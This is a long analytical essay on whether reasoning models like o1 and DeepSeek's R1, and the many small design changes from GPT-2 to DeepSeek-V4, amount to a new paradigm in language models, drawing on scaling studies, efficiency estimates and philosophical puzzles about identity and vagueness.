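AlphaZero's designers could use more computation to train the network or to search longer before each move. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained versions of it to play the board game Hex and found a simple rule for how much of one could replace a given amount of the other. This surprised him, because he had thought of search during play as taking much less computation than training. He later reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of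 them.

*STaR* (2022) applied a similar idea to language models. A model wrote out solutions step by step, and engineers trained it further on the ones that reached the correct answer. When it got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write an explanation that led to it. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. The method failed with GPT-2, which could not reason well enough to get started, even in arithmetic. It also worked badly on yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the correct answer and then train on poor reasoning.

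By the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis had described merging systems like AlphaGo with large language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then announced o1. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the answer, but it did not publish the method.

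DeepSeek made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no human examples of reasoning. At each training step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each and was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also began to check its own work and to try other approaches when one failed. Part of the gain came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

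R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a further round of ordinary training, and rewards based on human preferences. R1-Zero is the better test case because its last stage relies almost entirely on automatically checked rewards.

### More computation for each answer

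Developers can use inference-time compute, the computation a trained model does while answering, in several ways. They can let the model write for longer. They can sample many answers and take the most common one, which works if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If they have a way of scoring answers, they can sample many and choose the one that scores highest.

OpenAI reports these figures for the 2024 AIME:

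| Method | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 answers by a learned score | not reported | 93% |

Voting used 64 times as much computation but raised GPT-4o's score by only four percentage points, because the model's usual answer was wrong. Reasoning training let o1 use extra computation differently, by writing a long answer in which it could find and correct mistakes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compares a base model with its reasoning version and finds that most of the improvement came from reasoning for longer, about 30 times longer in his example. The training alone gave a smaller boost when he held the length of the reasoning fixed.

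Ord also observes that accuracy on this kind of test commonly rises from about 20% to 80% when developers multiply inference-time compute by 100, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy cannot rise past 100%, and on some tests it levels off well below that.

### Architecture, objective and principle

The architecture test gives a clear answer for R1. In a 2025 blog post under the name antirez, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, argued that R1 is an ordinary language model. It produces one token at a time and has no component for explicit symbolic reasoning and no search program like AlphaZero's. If it tries several approaches to a problem, it writes them one after another in the same text. Sanfilippo thought o1 and its successor o3 were very likely built the same way, but OpenAI has kept their designs private.

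The training objective did change. In R1-Zero's last stage there is no human text to predict, and training instead raises the expected reward,

J = average of r over problems and the model's own attempts.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 corrections under next-token prediction, but only one signal, right or wrong, under reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute.

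Sanfilippo calls R1 "the same next token prediction" that critics had attacked. This correctly describes how R1 produces text, but doesn't fully describe what DeepSeek trained it to do. His better argument is based on the *s1* paper, which he cites as showing that about 1,000 worked examples are enough to get a pretrained model to reason in complex steps. If so little training is enough, the model must have acquired most of what it needs during pretraining.

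DeepSeek used R1's written reasoning to train several smaller models, a process called distillation. The smaller models learned to predict the next token of existing text, so they fit a baseline of "Transformers trained to predict the next token". R1 itself does not fit it. Two models that reason in much the same way can therefore be classified differently because one learned from a checker and the other from another model's writing.

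o1 and R1 look less novel under Arthur's definition of a new principle. Their purpose is to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The phenomenon they use is that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, which researchers had published by 2022. The principle is to use the check to choose which reasoning to reinforce, and STaR had done this for language models in March 2022. DeepSeek's method belongs to the policy gradient family, which dates from 1992. Compared with what was known at the end of 2023, o1 and R1 look like known parts combined in a new way and greatly scaled up.

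Two and a half years passed between STaR and o1, perhaps because the models of 2022 were too weak, which is a simpler explanation than a missing idea. STaR needed a model that already got some answers right, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a far better model than STaR did. But nobody has published an experiment applying R1-Zero's recipe to a pretrained model from 2022, so this explanation remains a guess.

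DeepSeek did make a discovery. Its researchers suspected that human examples might limit the model, and they found that it could develop long, self-correcting reasoning without them. Like the discovery of in-context learning in GPT-3, this showed what an old method could do with a better starting point and more computation.

### The tenfold estimate

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, August 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to test scores for a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the amount of compute at which the curve matched the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the amount the developer had used for the ordinary version of the same model.

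GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate science questions. Estimates of this kind across three tests and two companies' models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* quotes an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, when leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining.

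Ho and Berg acknowledge that their estimate is limited because they had few models to fit the curve to, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and couldn't remove the effect of other improvements made in the same period. About 90% of the benchmarks they examined showed some improvement, but reasoning models had little or no advantage on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

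The tenfold figure also leaves out the compute used to answer questions. From Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg infer that training and longer answers contributed about equally, and the longer answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 30,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP more than a short one. If the developer would otherwise have had to raise training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the longer answers use less compute in total until users have asked about 15 billion questions. The real number would be higher, because a model trained with more compute would probably be larger and use more compute per token.

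Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning training is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on the tests they used. But the Transformer's gain seems to depend on scale, and their figure for reasoning training comes from models of roughly one size. The test of scaling exponents requires knowing whether the gain grows as models get larger, which can't be determined from that figure.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

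With reasoning models, developers could also scale the compute used for reinforcement learning and for each answer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing reinforcement learning as the new focus of scaling in 2024, after companies had mainly scaled pretraining for several years. Forecasters mainly need to know how quickly the returns from this added compute fall.

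Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to this kind of training in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They modelled the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 5,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It solves 40% at that point, 56% after 50,000 hours and 59.6% after 500,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 percentage points, and the next adds less than four.

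In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. However, the prediction covered only one doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of fitted curve and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

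Khatri and colleagues say that the recipe that scaled best combined existing methods. Many popular refinements mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. One change, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Like the correction to Kaplan's rule, it repaired a fault. The programs that generated answers and the programs that updated the model had been rounding numbers differently, and the small discrepancies spoiled the training. When the same model was trained with the final recipe, the fix made little difference, apparently because other parts of the recipe already dealt with the problem.

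Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales badly. In the charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord found similar slopes when he compared o3 with o1, and GPT-5 with o3.

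These gains were cheap at first because companies had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 10 between o1 and o3 would have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over, and that companies would have to rely on longer and more expensive answers.

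Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with DeepSeek's method, although the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI does. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. In April 2025 a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months.

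The reply weakens Ord's forecast more than it weakens his reading of the charts. He may well be right about the slope for o1 and o3, but that slope depends on the methods and training problems of 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who treats it as a permanent property of reinforcement learning assumes that nobody will improve those methods and problems.

### Whether the overall trend changed

If reasoning models were a large enough advance, general measures of AI progress should have risen faster after they appeared. Two measures did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, in data up to December 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of software task a model completes half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024,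 compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The faster rate amounts to about 17-fold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the slower one.

Both measures have limits. In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months. METR also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. Epoch's index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the top may not represent the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain at the bottom.

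The cause of the change is harder still to identify. Epoch's break falls five months before OpenAI announced o1, although a date estimated from a few record-setting models could easily be wrong by that much. Companies were also spending more on computation, improving their training data, and building software that lets models use tools and work on a task for hours, any of which could have raised the scores.

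A better comparison is between reasoning and ordinary models released at about the same time. Ho and Berg found that ordinary models were improving slowly on a mock version of the AIME, and that reasoning models scored far above that trend. On the photograph test, the two groups performed similarly. So reasoning training probably caused a break from the trend in mathematics and in other subjects where a program can check the answer. How much it contributed to the general indices is unknown, partly because companies have concentrated on those same subjects.

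### Whether training adds abilities

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to use a solution it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

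On a test with two problems, the model might solve one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time before the training. Afterwards, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| Attempts, k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once. Given enough attempts, the original model solves more of the test.

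Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the score for 256 attempts. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. But a distilled model, which had learned from R1's writing, scored higher than its base model however many attempts they allowed.

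A model that makes hundreds of attempts may get a numerical answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Luck is hardly a concern in programming, where a model can't pass a full set of tests by guessing. Their other main evidence, that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, is thinner because it comes from only two problems.

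The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they did not train for long enough, and they had left open whether more training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

Cheng and colleagues obtained both outcomes in one set of experiments. Usually, especially in mathematics, training raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

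The researchers also sorted the models' solutions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem than the base model, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

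A wider range of solved problems doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy, either. Suppose a base model has a strategy that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts is about 10%. If training makes the same strategy succeed once in 100 attempts, the chance becomes almost 100%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a shift in the use of existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of solved problems.

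The distinction between ability and reliability also fails for long tasks. If a task needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. The training has taught it no new kind of step, but a user would say that it had gained an ability. Counting any chance of success as ability, however small, would also set almost no limit on what a model can do, since a program that typed tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

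Their result is good evidence that the short training runs common in early 2025 mostly made existing skills more reliable. It supports the view that much of the models' ability came from pretraining, and it counts against describing such training as the source of a new kind of reasoning. It is much weaker evidence for forecasting that the effects of such training will be small.

### The "not just LLMs" dispute

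Sanfilippo's post attacked people who had called language models a dead end. He accused them of saving face by attributing the new results to o1 and R1 being "not just LLMs", which in Lakatos's terms is monster-barring. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what a given critic had predicted, and readers can't check that because he named nobody.

| Claim made before o1 | Position after R1-Zero |
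|---|---|
| A Transformer that writes one token at a time cannot do competition mathematics without a separate symbolic program | Refuted |
| A network trained only to predict human writing will not learn to do competition mathematics | Undecided, because R1-Zero had other training |
| Developers will get there by enlarging pretraining alone | Not confirmed, for the same reason |

Someone who made the first claim is changing the definition if they now say that R1 is "not just" a language model, but someone who made the second can fairly point out the extra training. The distilled models don't settle the second claim, because although they were trained only to predict text, that text came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

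Enthusiasts can change definitions too. Someone who predicted in 2022 that training larger models on more text would be enough, and who now counts R1 as a success for "LLMs", has added reinforcement learning to the prediction without acknowledging it. Sanfilippo's conclusion that reasoning models "are just LLMs" is right about their architecture, but it doesn't mean that pretraining alone produced the AIME scores.

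The verdict also depends on the baseline's date. Christiano's 2016 post already named reinforcement learning as the likely way to train prosaic AGI, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an expected ingredient if the baseline comes from that post.

A baseline from December 2023 might describe a Transformer that developers pretrain on text, adjust with human ratings, and expect to answer briefly. R1-Zero's automatic checks and very long answers fall outside that description, so it counts as a new method. But it doesn't count as a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, because AlphaZero and STaR had already used its main principle. In 2023, it was largely right to say both that chatbots needed a different kind of training, as a sceptic might have, and that the field already knew what kind, as an optimist might have.

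## Many small changes taken together

Reasoning training was a single identifiable addition to language models, so people can assess it on its own. Most changes since 2019 have been smaller, such as a new formula between layers or a better filter for training text, and few people would call any of them a new idea about intelligence. But engineers have made so many of these changes that a leading model of 2026 has few of GPT-2's components unchanged. Someone who judges each change separately could therefore miss a new paradigm made up of many small changes.

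### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient model to compare with GPT-2, because DeepSeek released its weights and described its design at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-2, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The details of GPT-2 come from Radford and colleagues and from OpenAI's published code.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Verdict |
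|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A learned vector for each position | Rotary encoding on 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key | Replaced |
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler formula, also applied to queries and keys | Modified |
| Activation (the formula between layers) | GELU | SwiGLU, with a cap on large values | Replaced |
| Attention | All earlier tokens, up to 1,024 | Merged and selected entries, up to a million tokens | Modified |
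| Feed-forward network | One for all tokens | 384 experts, 6 per token, plus one for all tokens | Replaced |
| Links between layers | Output added to input | Four parallel copies with learned mixing | Modified |
| Optimiser | Probably Adam | Muon for most parameters, AdamW for the rest | Replaced |
| Training text | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | Replaced |
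| Pretraining objective | Next token | Next token, with a smaller weight on the token after it | Kept, with an addition |
| Post-training | None | Worked examples, reinforcement learning, distillation | Added |
| Overall plan | Alternating attention and feed-forward layers, one token of output at a time | The same | Kept |

Attention has kept its name, but much inside it has changed. GPT-2 compares each token with every earlier one. V4-Pro alternates two schemes that need less computation. In the first, the network merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into a single entry, scores the entries quickly, and attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. In the second, it merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the merged entries. In both, it also attends to the latest 128 tokens individually. At the end of a million-token text, the first scheme attends to 1,152 entries and the second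 to about 7,900. In both schemes, dot products between queries and keys still determine the weights, as they did in 2017.

The links between layers are harder to classify. Modular's *Transformer block*, a programming tutorial, writes each step of GPT-2 as

x ← x + F(norm(x)),

where F is an attention layer or a feed-forward network. V4-Pro carries four copies of the running state, stacked in a matrix X, and computes

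X ← BX + C·F(AX).

A blends the four copies into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the copies, and B mixes the copies together. The entries of B can't be negative, and every row and column adds up to 1, which keeps the copies from growing as they pass through the network. With one copy instead of four, B would have to equal 1, and the formula would be GPT-2's with two adjustable weights. One could reasonably call this part either replaced or kept.

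Designers sometimes bring old parts back. The 2017 Transformer normalised after each layer, and GPT-2 normalised before it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) points out that OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, again normalise after each layer. DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has an encoder followed by a decoder, as the 2017 Transformer did and GPT-2 did not. DeepSeek calls both of its models Transformers.

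### The ship and the heap

Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of the hero Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that somebody saved the old planks and built a second ship from them, which would have the original parts but not the first ship's continuous history.

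The sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap, is a puzzle about vague words. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, and by repeating this reasoning you can show that a single grain is a heap. For language models the argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 belongs to the GPT-2 paradigm.
2. If a model belongs to that paradigm, so does any model that differs from it by one small change.
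3. A chain of small changes leads from GPT-2 to V4-Pro.
4. Therefore V4-Pro belongs to the GPT-2 paradigm.

The argument is valid and its premises look plausible, but the second is weak because small differences add up. Suppose a judge lists ten parts and counts two models as alike if they differ in no more than three. If engineers replace a different part each year, models three years apart count as alike, but the models from years 0 and 9 differ in nine parts. A judge who compares each model only with its predecessor will therefore never find a break that comparing the first and last models may reveal.

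Comparing the first and last models can't show when the break occurred. If a model counts as new once more than three of its ten parts have been replaced, the fourth replacement makes it new, even if that replacement is the most trivial of the ten. It would be more sensible to call a model old if up to three parts have been replaced, new if seven or more have, and undecided in between. The count also depends on who lists the parts, since someone else could divide the same network into five or fifty.

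Philosophers' answers to the ship puzzle correspond to three ways of deciding whether V4-Pro and GPT-2 are the same kind of system:

- **By parts**, V4-Pro is mostly new if "GELU" and "Adam" are parts, and mostly old if the parts are "attention" and "a feed-forward network".
- **By function**, it is new. GPT-2 continued a text, while V4-Pro answers questions and uses software tools in long tasks. But GPT-3 could also do things GPT-2 couldn't, with almost the same parts, so a change of function doesn't show that the method changed.
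- **By lineage**, it is old, because engineers made each model by modifying earlier ones. But recurrent translators led to the Transformer in the same way. Lineage is useful for history and nearly useless for judging novelty, because almost nothing fails the test.

The three cores proposed earlier avoid the heap paradox because each is a short list of commitments rather than a degree of resemblance. V4-Pro fits Core A, neural networks trained by gradient descent. It does not fit Core B, Transformers trained to predict the next token, because of its post-training. It is a borderline case for Core C, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models, then trained V4-Pro to match their predictions on text that V4-Pro had written. V4-Pro fits Core C if the specialists' training counts as part of its own.

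In each case, one or two changes determine whether the advance counts as a break from the old method, and engineers could make a hundred others without affecting the result. Small changes can add up to a break only under a different kind of baseline, one that limits a quantity such as the number of replaced parts or the amount of computation the old method may use.

### What the changes achieved

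A list of parts gives a trivial replacement the same weight as an important one. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that measured the effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for training a language model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and averaged each model's scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

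At 10^19 FLOP, better recipes accounted for a 3.7-fold gain in compute and better text for a 12.0-fold gain. Patel and Han also filled in a grid of all seven recipes and all seven text collections at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text.

The formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores. On this measure, a better recipe helps about as much with one text as with another, although ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components within a recipe depend on each other. The remaining 12% includes interactions and noise, which are hard to separate because Patel and Han trained only one model for each square of the grid.

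Measured in compute, the two gains are not fully independent. If they multiplied, the total over six years would be about 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over that period.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives some evidence from a larger model that the training text matters a great deal. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests after general pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, and 59.8 with the same architecture after roughly 0.1 trillion more tokens from a more selective mixture. Some of that gain may come from other settings, since developers usually reduce the size of the training steps at this stage. The Olmo team attributes most of the improvement over OLMo 2 in science, mathematics and code to its emphasis on technical text.

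Changes to the models did matter. Patel and Han argue that these changes helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable. A recipe can be efficient in a small experiment and still fail on a large run because the numbers grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. They compare the old recipes to a sailboat and the new ones to a container ship, which need not be faster but carries more and is harder to sink.

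The memory needed for long texts is an example. The table gives rough estimates of how much a network with 61 layers, like V4-Pro, needs to store the keys and values for a million tokens.

| Design | Memory |
|---|---|
| As in GPT-2, with separate keys and values for each of 128 heads | 4,000 GB |
| A common later design, with 8 sets of keys and values | 250 GB |
| One set for all heads, with the same numbers serving as key and value | 62 GB |
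| The same, with tokens merged as in V4-Pro | 8 GB |
| The same, with most numbers stored at lower precision | 5 GB |

The last estimate uses DeepSeek's own statement that V4 needs about 2% of the memory of the common design. None of these steps looks profound, yet together they reduce memory use about 800-fold. Patel and Han's experiment could not have detected this reduction, because it used texts of 2,048 tokens.

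V4-Pro's training took roughly 10^25 FLOP, about a million times as much as Patel and Han's largest runs. DeepSeek had trouble keeping it stable, and the error sometimes jumped upwards. The engineers found that it helped to cap large values and to choose the experts for each token using slightly older parameters. They say they don't have a full theoretical explanation of why either remedy works. These fixes are structural deepening in Arthur's sense and required considerable skill, but they aren't evidence of a new understanding of intelligence.

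The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for leading models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large networks, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their newest recipe also did not use a mixture of experts, and they did not test post-training.

### Tenfold in eight years or fourfold a year

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February essay, divides progress in language models into five kinds:

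- **The core learning algorithm**, including architecture and optimiser. Apart from the Transformer itself and sensible settings for it, Byrnes thinks these changes have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer texts.** He considers these changes very important but doesn't know how to measure them.
- **Optimisations for particular hardware.** These have a ceiling, since a chip can't do more than 100% of the work it was built for.
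- **Better data**, including text that larger models have written for smaller ones.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well**, such as reinforcement learning, images and the use of tools.

His tenfold limit is a rough guess. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5 for five other changes combined that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything else, which multiply to about 9. A reader replied with a list of fifteen techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that those experiments had not covered, and claimed that Muon alone is worth a factor of about 2. If so, Muon accounts for the whole allowance for everything else, and the limit holds only if the remaining techniques add almost nothing. The limit looks a little low for 2026 models, but not by orders of magnitude unless many of those techniques become more valuable with scale.

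Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost of training it at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, roughly a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, the learning algorithm for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better training text for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

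Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a much higher estimate. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that the total gain had reached about 4 times a year, up from 1.68 times a year in a paper his team published in 2020. The gain comes from "compute multipliers", discoveries that each let a company get the same result for less money. He says companies often find small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes ones of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times.

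If efficiency grew 4-fold each year, it would grow about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold unbelievable, and suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. For example, suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the share falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, someone could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an estimate of hardware growth that assumes all the new chips run at 60% already includes that improvement.

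Amodei has seen results that outsiders have not, while Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model. But Amodei's guess was only for the rate in 2025, and it covers running models more efficiently on hardware as well as improving their design, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a still higher best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from data and post-training. Its author was uneasy about this rate because it implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms don't look different enough to explain it.

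Even the highest of these rates would not show that a new paradigm had arrived, because efficiency measures how few resources people need to get a result they could already get. Byrnes distinguishes doing the same thing better from trying to do something different. He was interested in an older debate about doing the same thing better. One side thinks people in machine learning quickly approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other thinks they need thousands of person-years to find many improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

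Christiano took an extreme version of the first position in 2018. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the data, hardware and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the best results in supervised and reinforcement learning within three years. If he was right, most of the small improvements were easy to find once the machines existed. Byrnes leans the same way and thinks the history of language models gives this view some support, but he makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which may be hard to discover.

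His distinction between "better" and "different" isn't always sharp. Another reader objected that reasoning training can count as an efficiency gain, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Ho and Berg got their tenfold estimate this way. A change is clearly "different" only when the old method couldn't do the same job with any affordable amount of computation.

### Mail coaches and radio waves

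Schumpeter remarked that adding mail coaches never produces a railway, and his later *Creative Destruction* describes the history of transport from the mail coach to the aeroplane as a series of revolutions. The remark is often a good answer to people who expect quantity to produce something new. But it is about having more of the same thing, so it applies much less to a developer who replaces most of a network's parts than to one who only enlarges it.

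In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) offers a different account, borrowed from evolutionary biology. He argues that the critical event is usually the application of a technology to a new domain, rather than a transformation of the technology itself. Similarly, a species may split when part of its population moves to a new habitat. The new domain has its own criteria for success and may have more resources, so engineers may develop a new form of the technology, which can then spread and replace older ones. His example is wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to mobile telephony. Hertz needed only to detect radio waves, whereas a telephone company must transmit clear speech and handle many calls at once.

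Railways fit this account fairly well. Mines used both rails and steam engines before anyone combined them to carry passengers between cities. So Schumpeter's claim that coaches would never have become a railway is compatible with Levinthal's claim that the railway needed no sudden technical leap.

Language models have also moved to new domains, from continuing a passage to answering questions and then to working for hours with software tools. A limit of 1,024 tokens was adequate for continuing a passage but would make a model nearly useless for hours of work with tools. DeepSeek gives long reasoning and long tasks as its reasons for redesigning attention, as one would expect from Levinthal's account. His account is also a reason not to infer a new idea from a rapid change in how people use a technology. The change may have come from the new use, with only small technical steps before and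 after it.

### When accumulation should count

A judge can decide whether small changes amount to a new method in four steps:

1. Fix the two endpoints, the task, and a cost limit for the old method. A reasonable limit is ten times what the new method costs.
2. Give the old method the new text and hardware, and ask whether it can do the task within the limit. If it can, the changes are refinements, however many there are.
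3. If it can't, add the changes to the old method one at a time. If one of them is enough by itself, judge that change alone.
4. If only a group of changes is enough, count the group as a new method. Call it a new insight only if somebody can state a principle that the group relies on and that was unknown at the date of the baseline.

GPT-2's attention needs about 800 times as much memory as V4-Pro's to store a text of a million tokens, so it fails the second step. Sharing one set of keys and values between all the heads comes closest to being enough alone, but it still needs about 12 times as much memory as V4-Pro's attention. The group of changes therefore counts as a new method for handling very long texts, but only narrowly, because a judge who had set the limit at 20 times would have credited the sharing alone. The principle is to keep a compact record of the text and consult only part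 of it. By 2019, researchers had published versions of attention that read only part of a text, so the group does not count as a fundamental new insight.

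## Novelty that matters for alignment methods

An alignment researcher can ignore most changes to a language model if her methods still work on the new version. She has to look for safety-relevant novelty, which is any change that breaks an assumption an alignment method depends on, even if the change is small in engineering terms. In 2016, Christiano expected few such changes because he thought that alignment proposals depended only weakly on most design details and that even an AGI built on a new idea would share techniques with a prosaic one.

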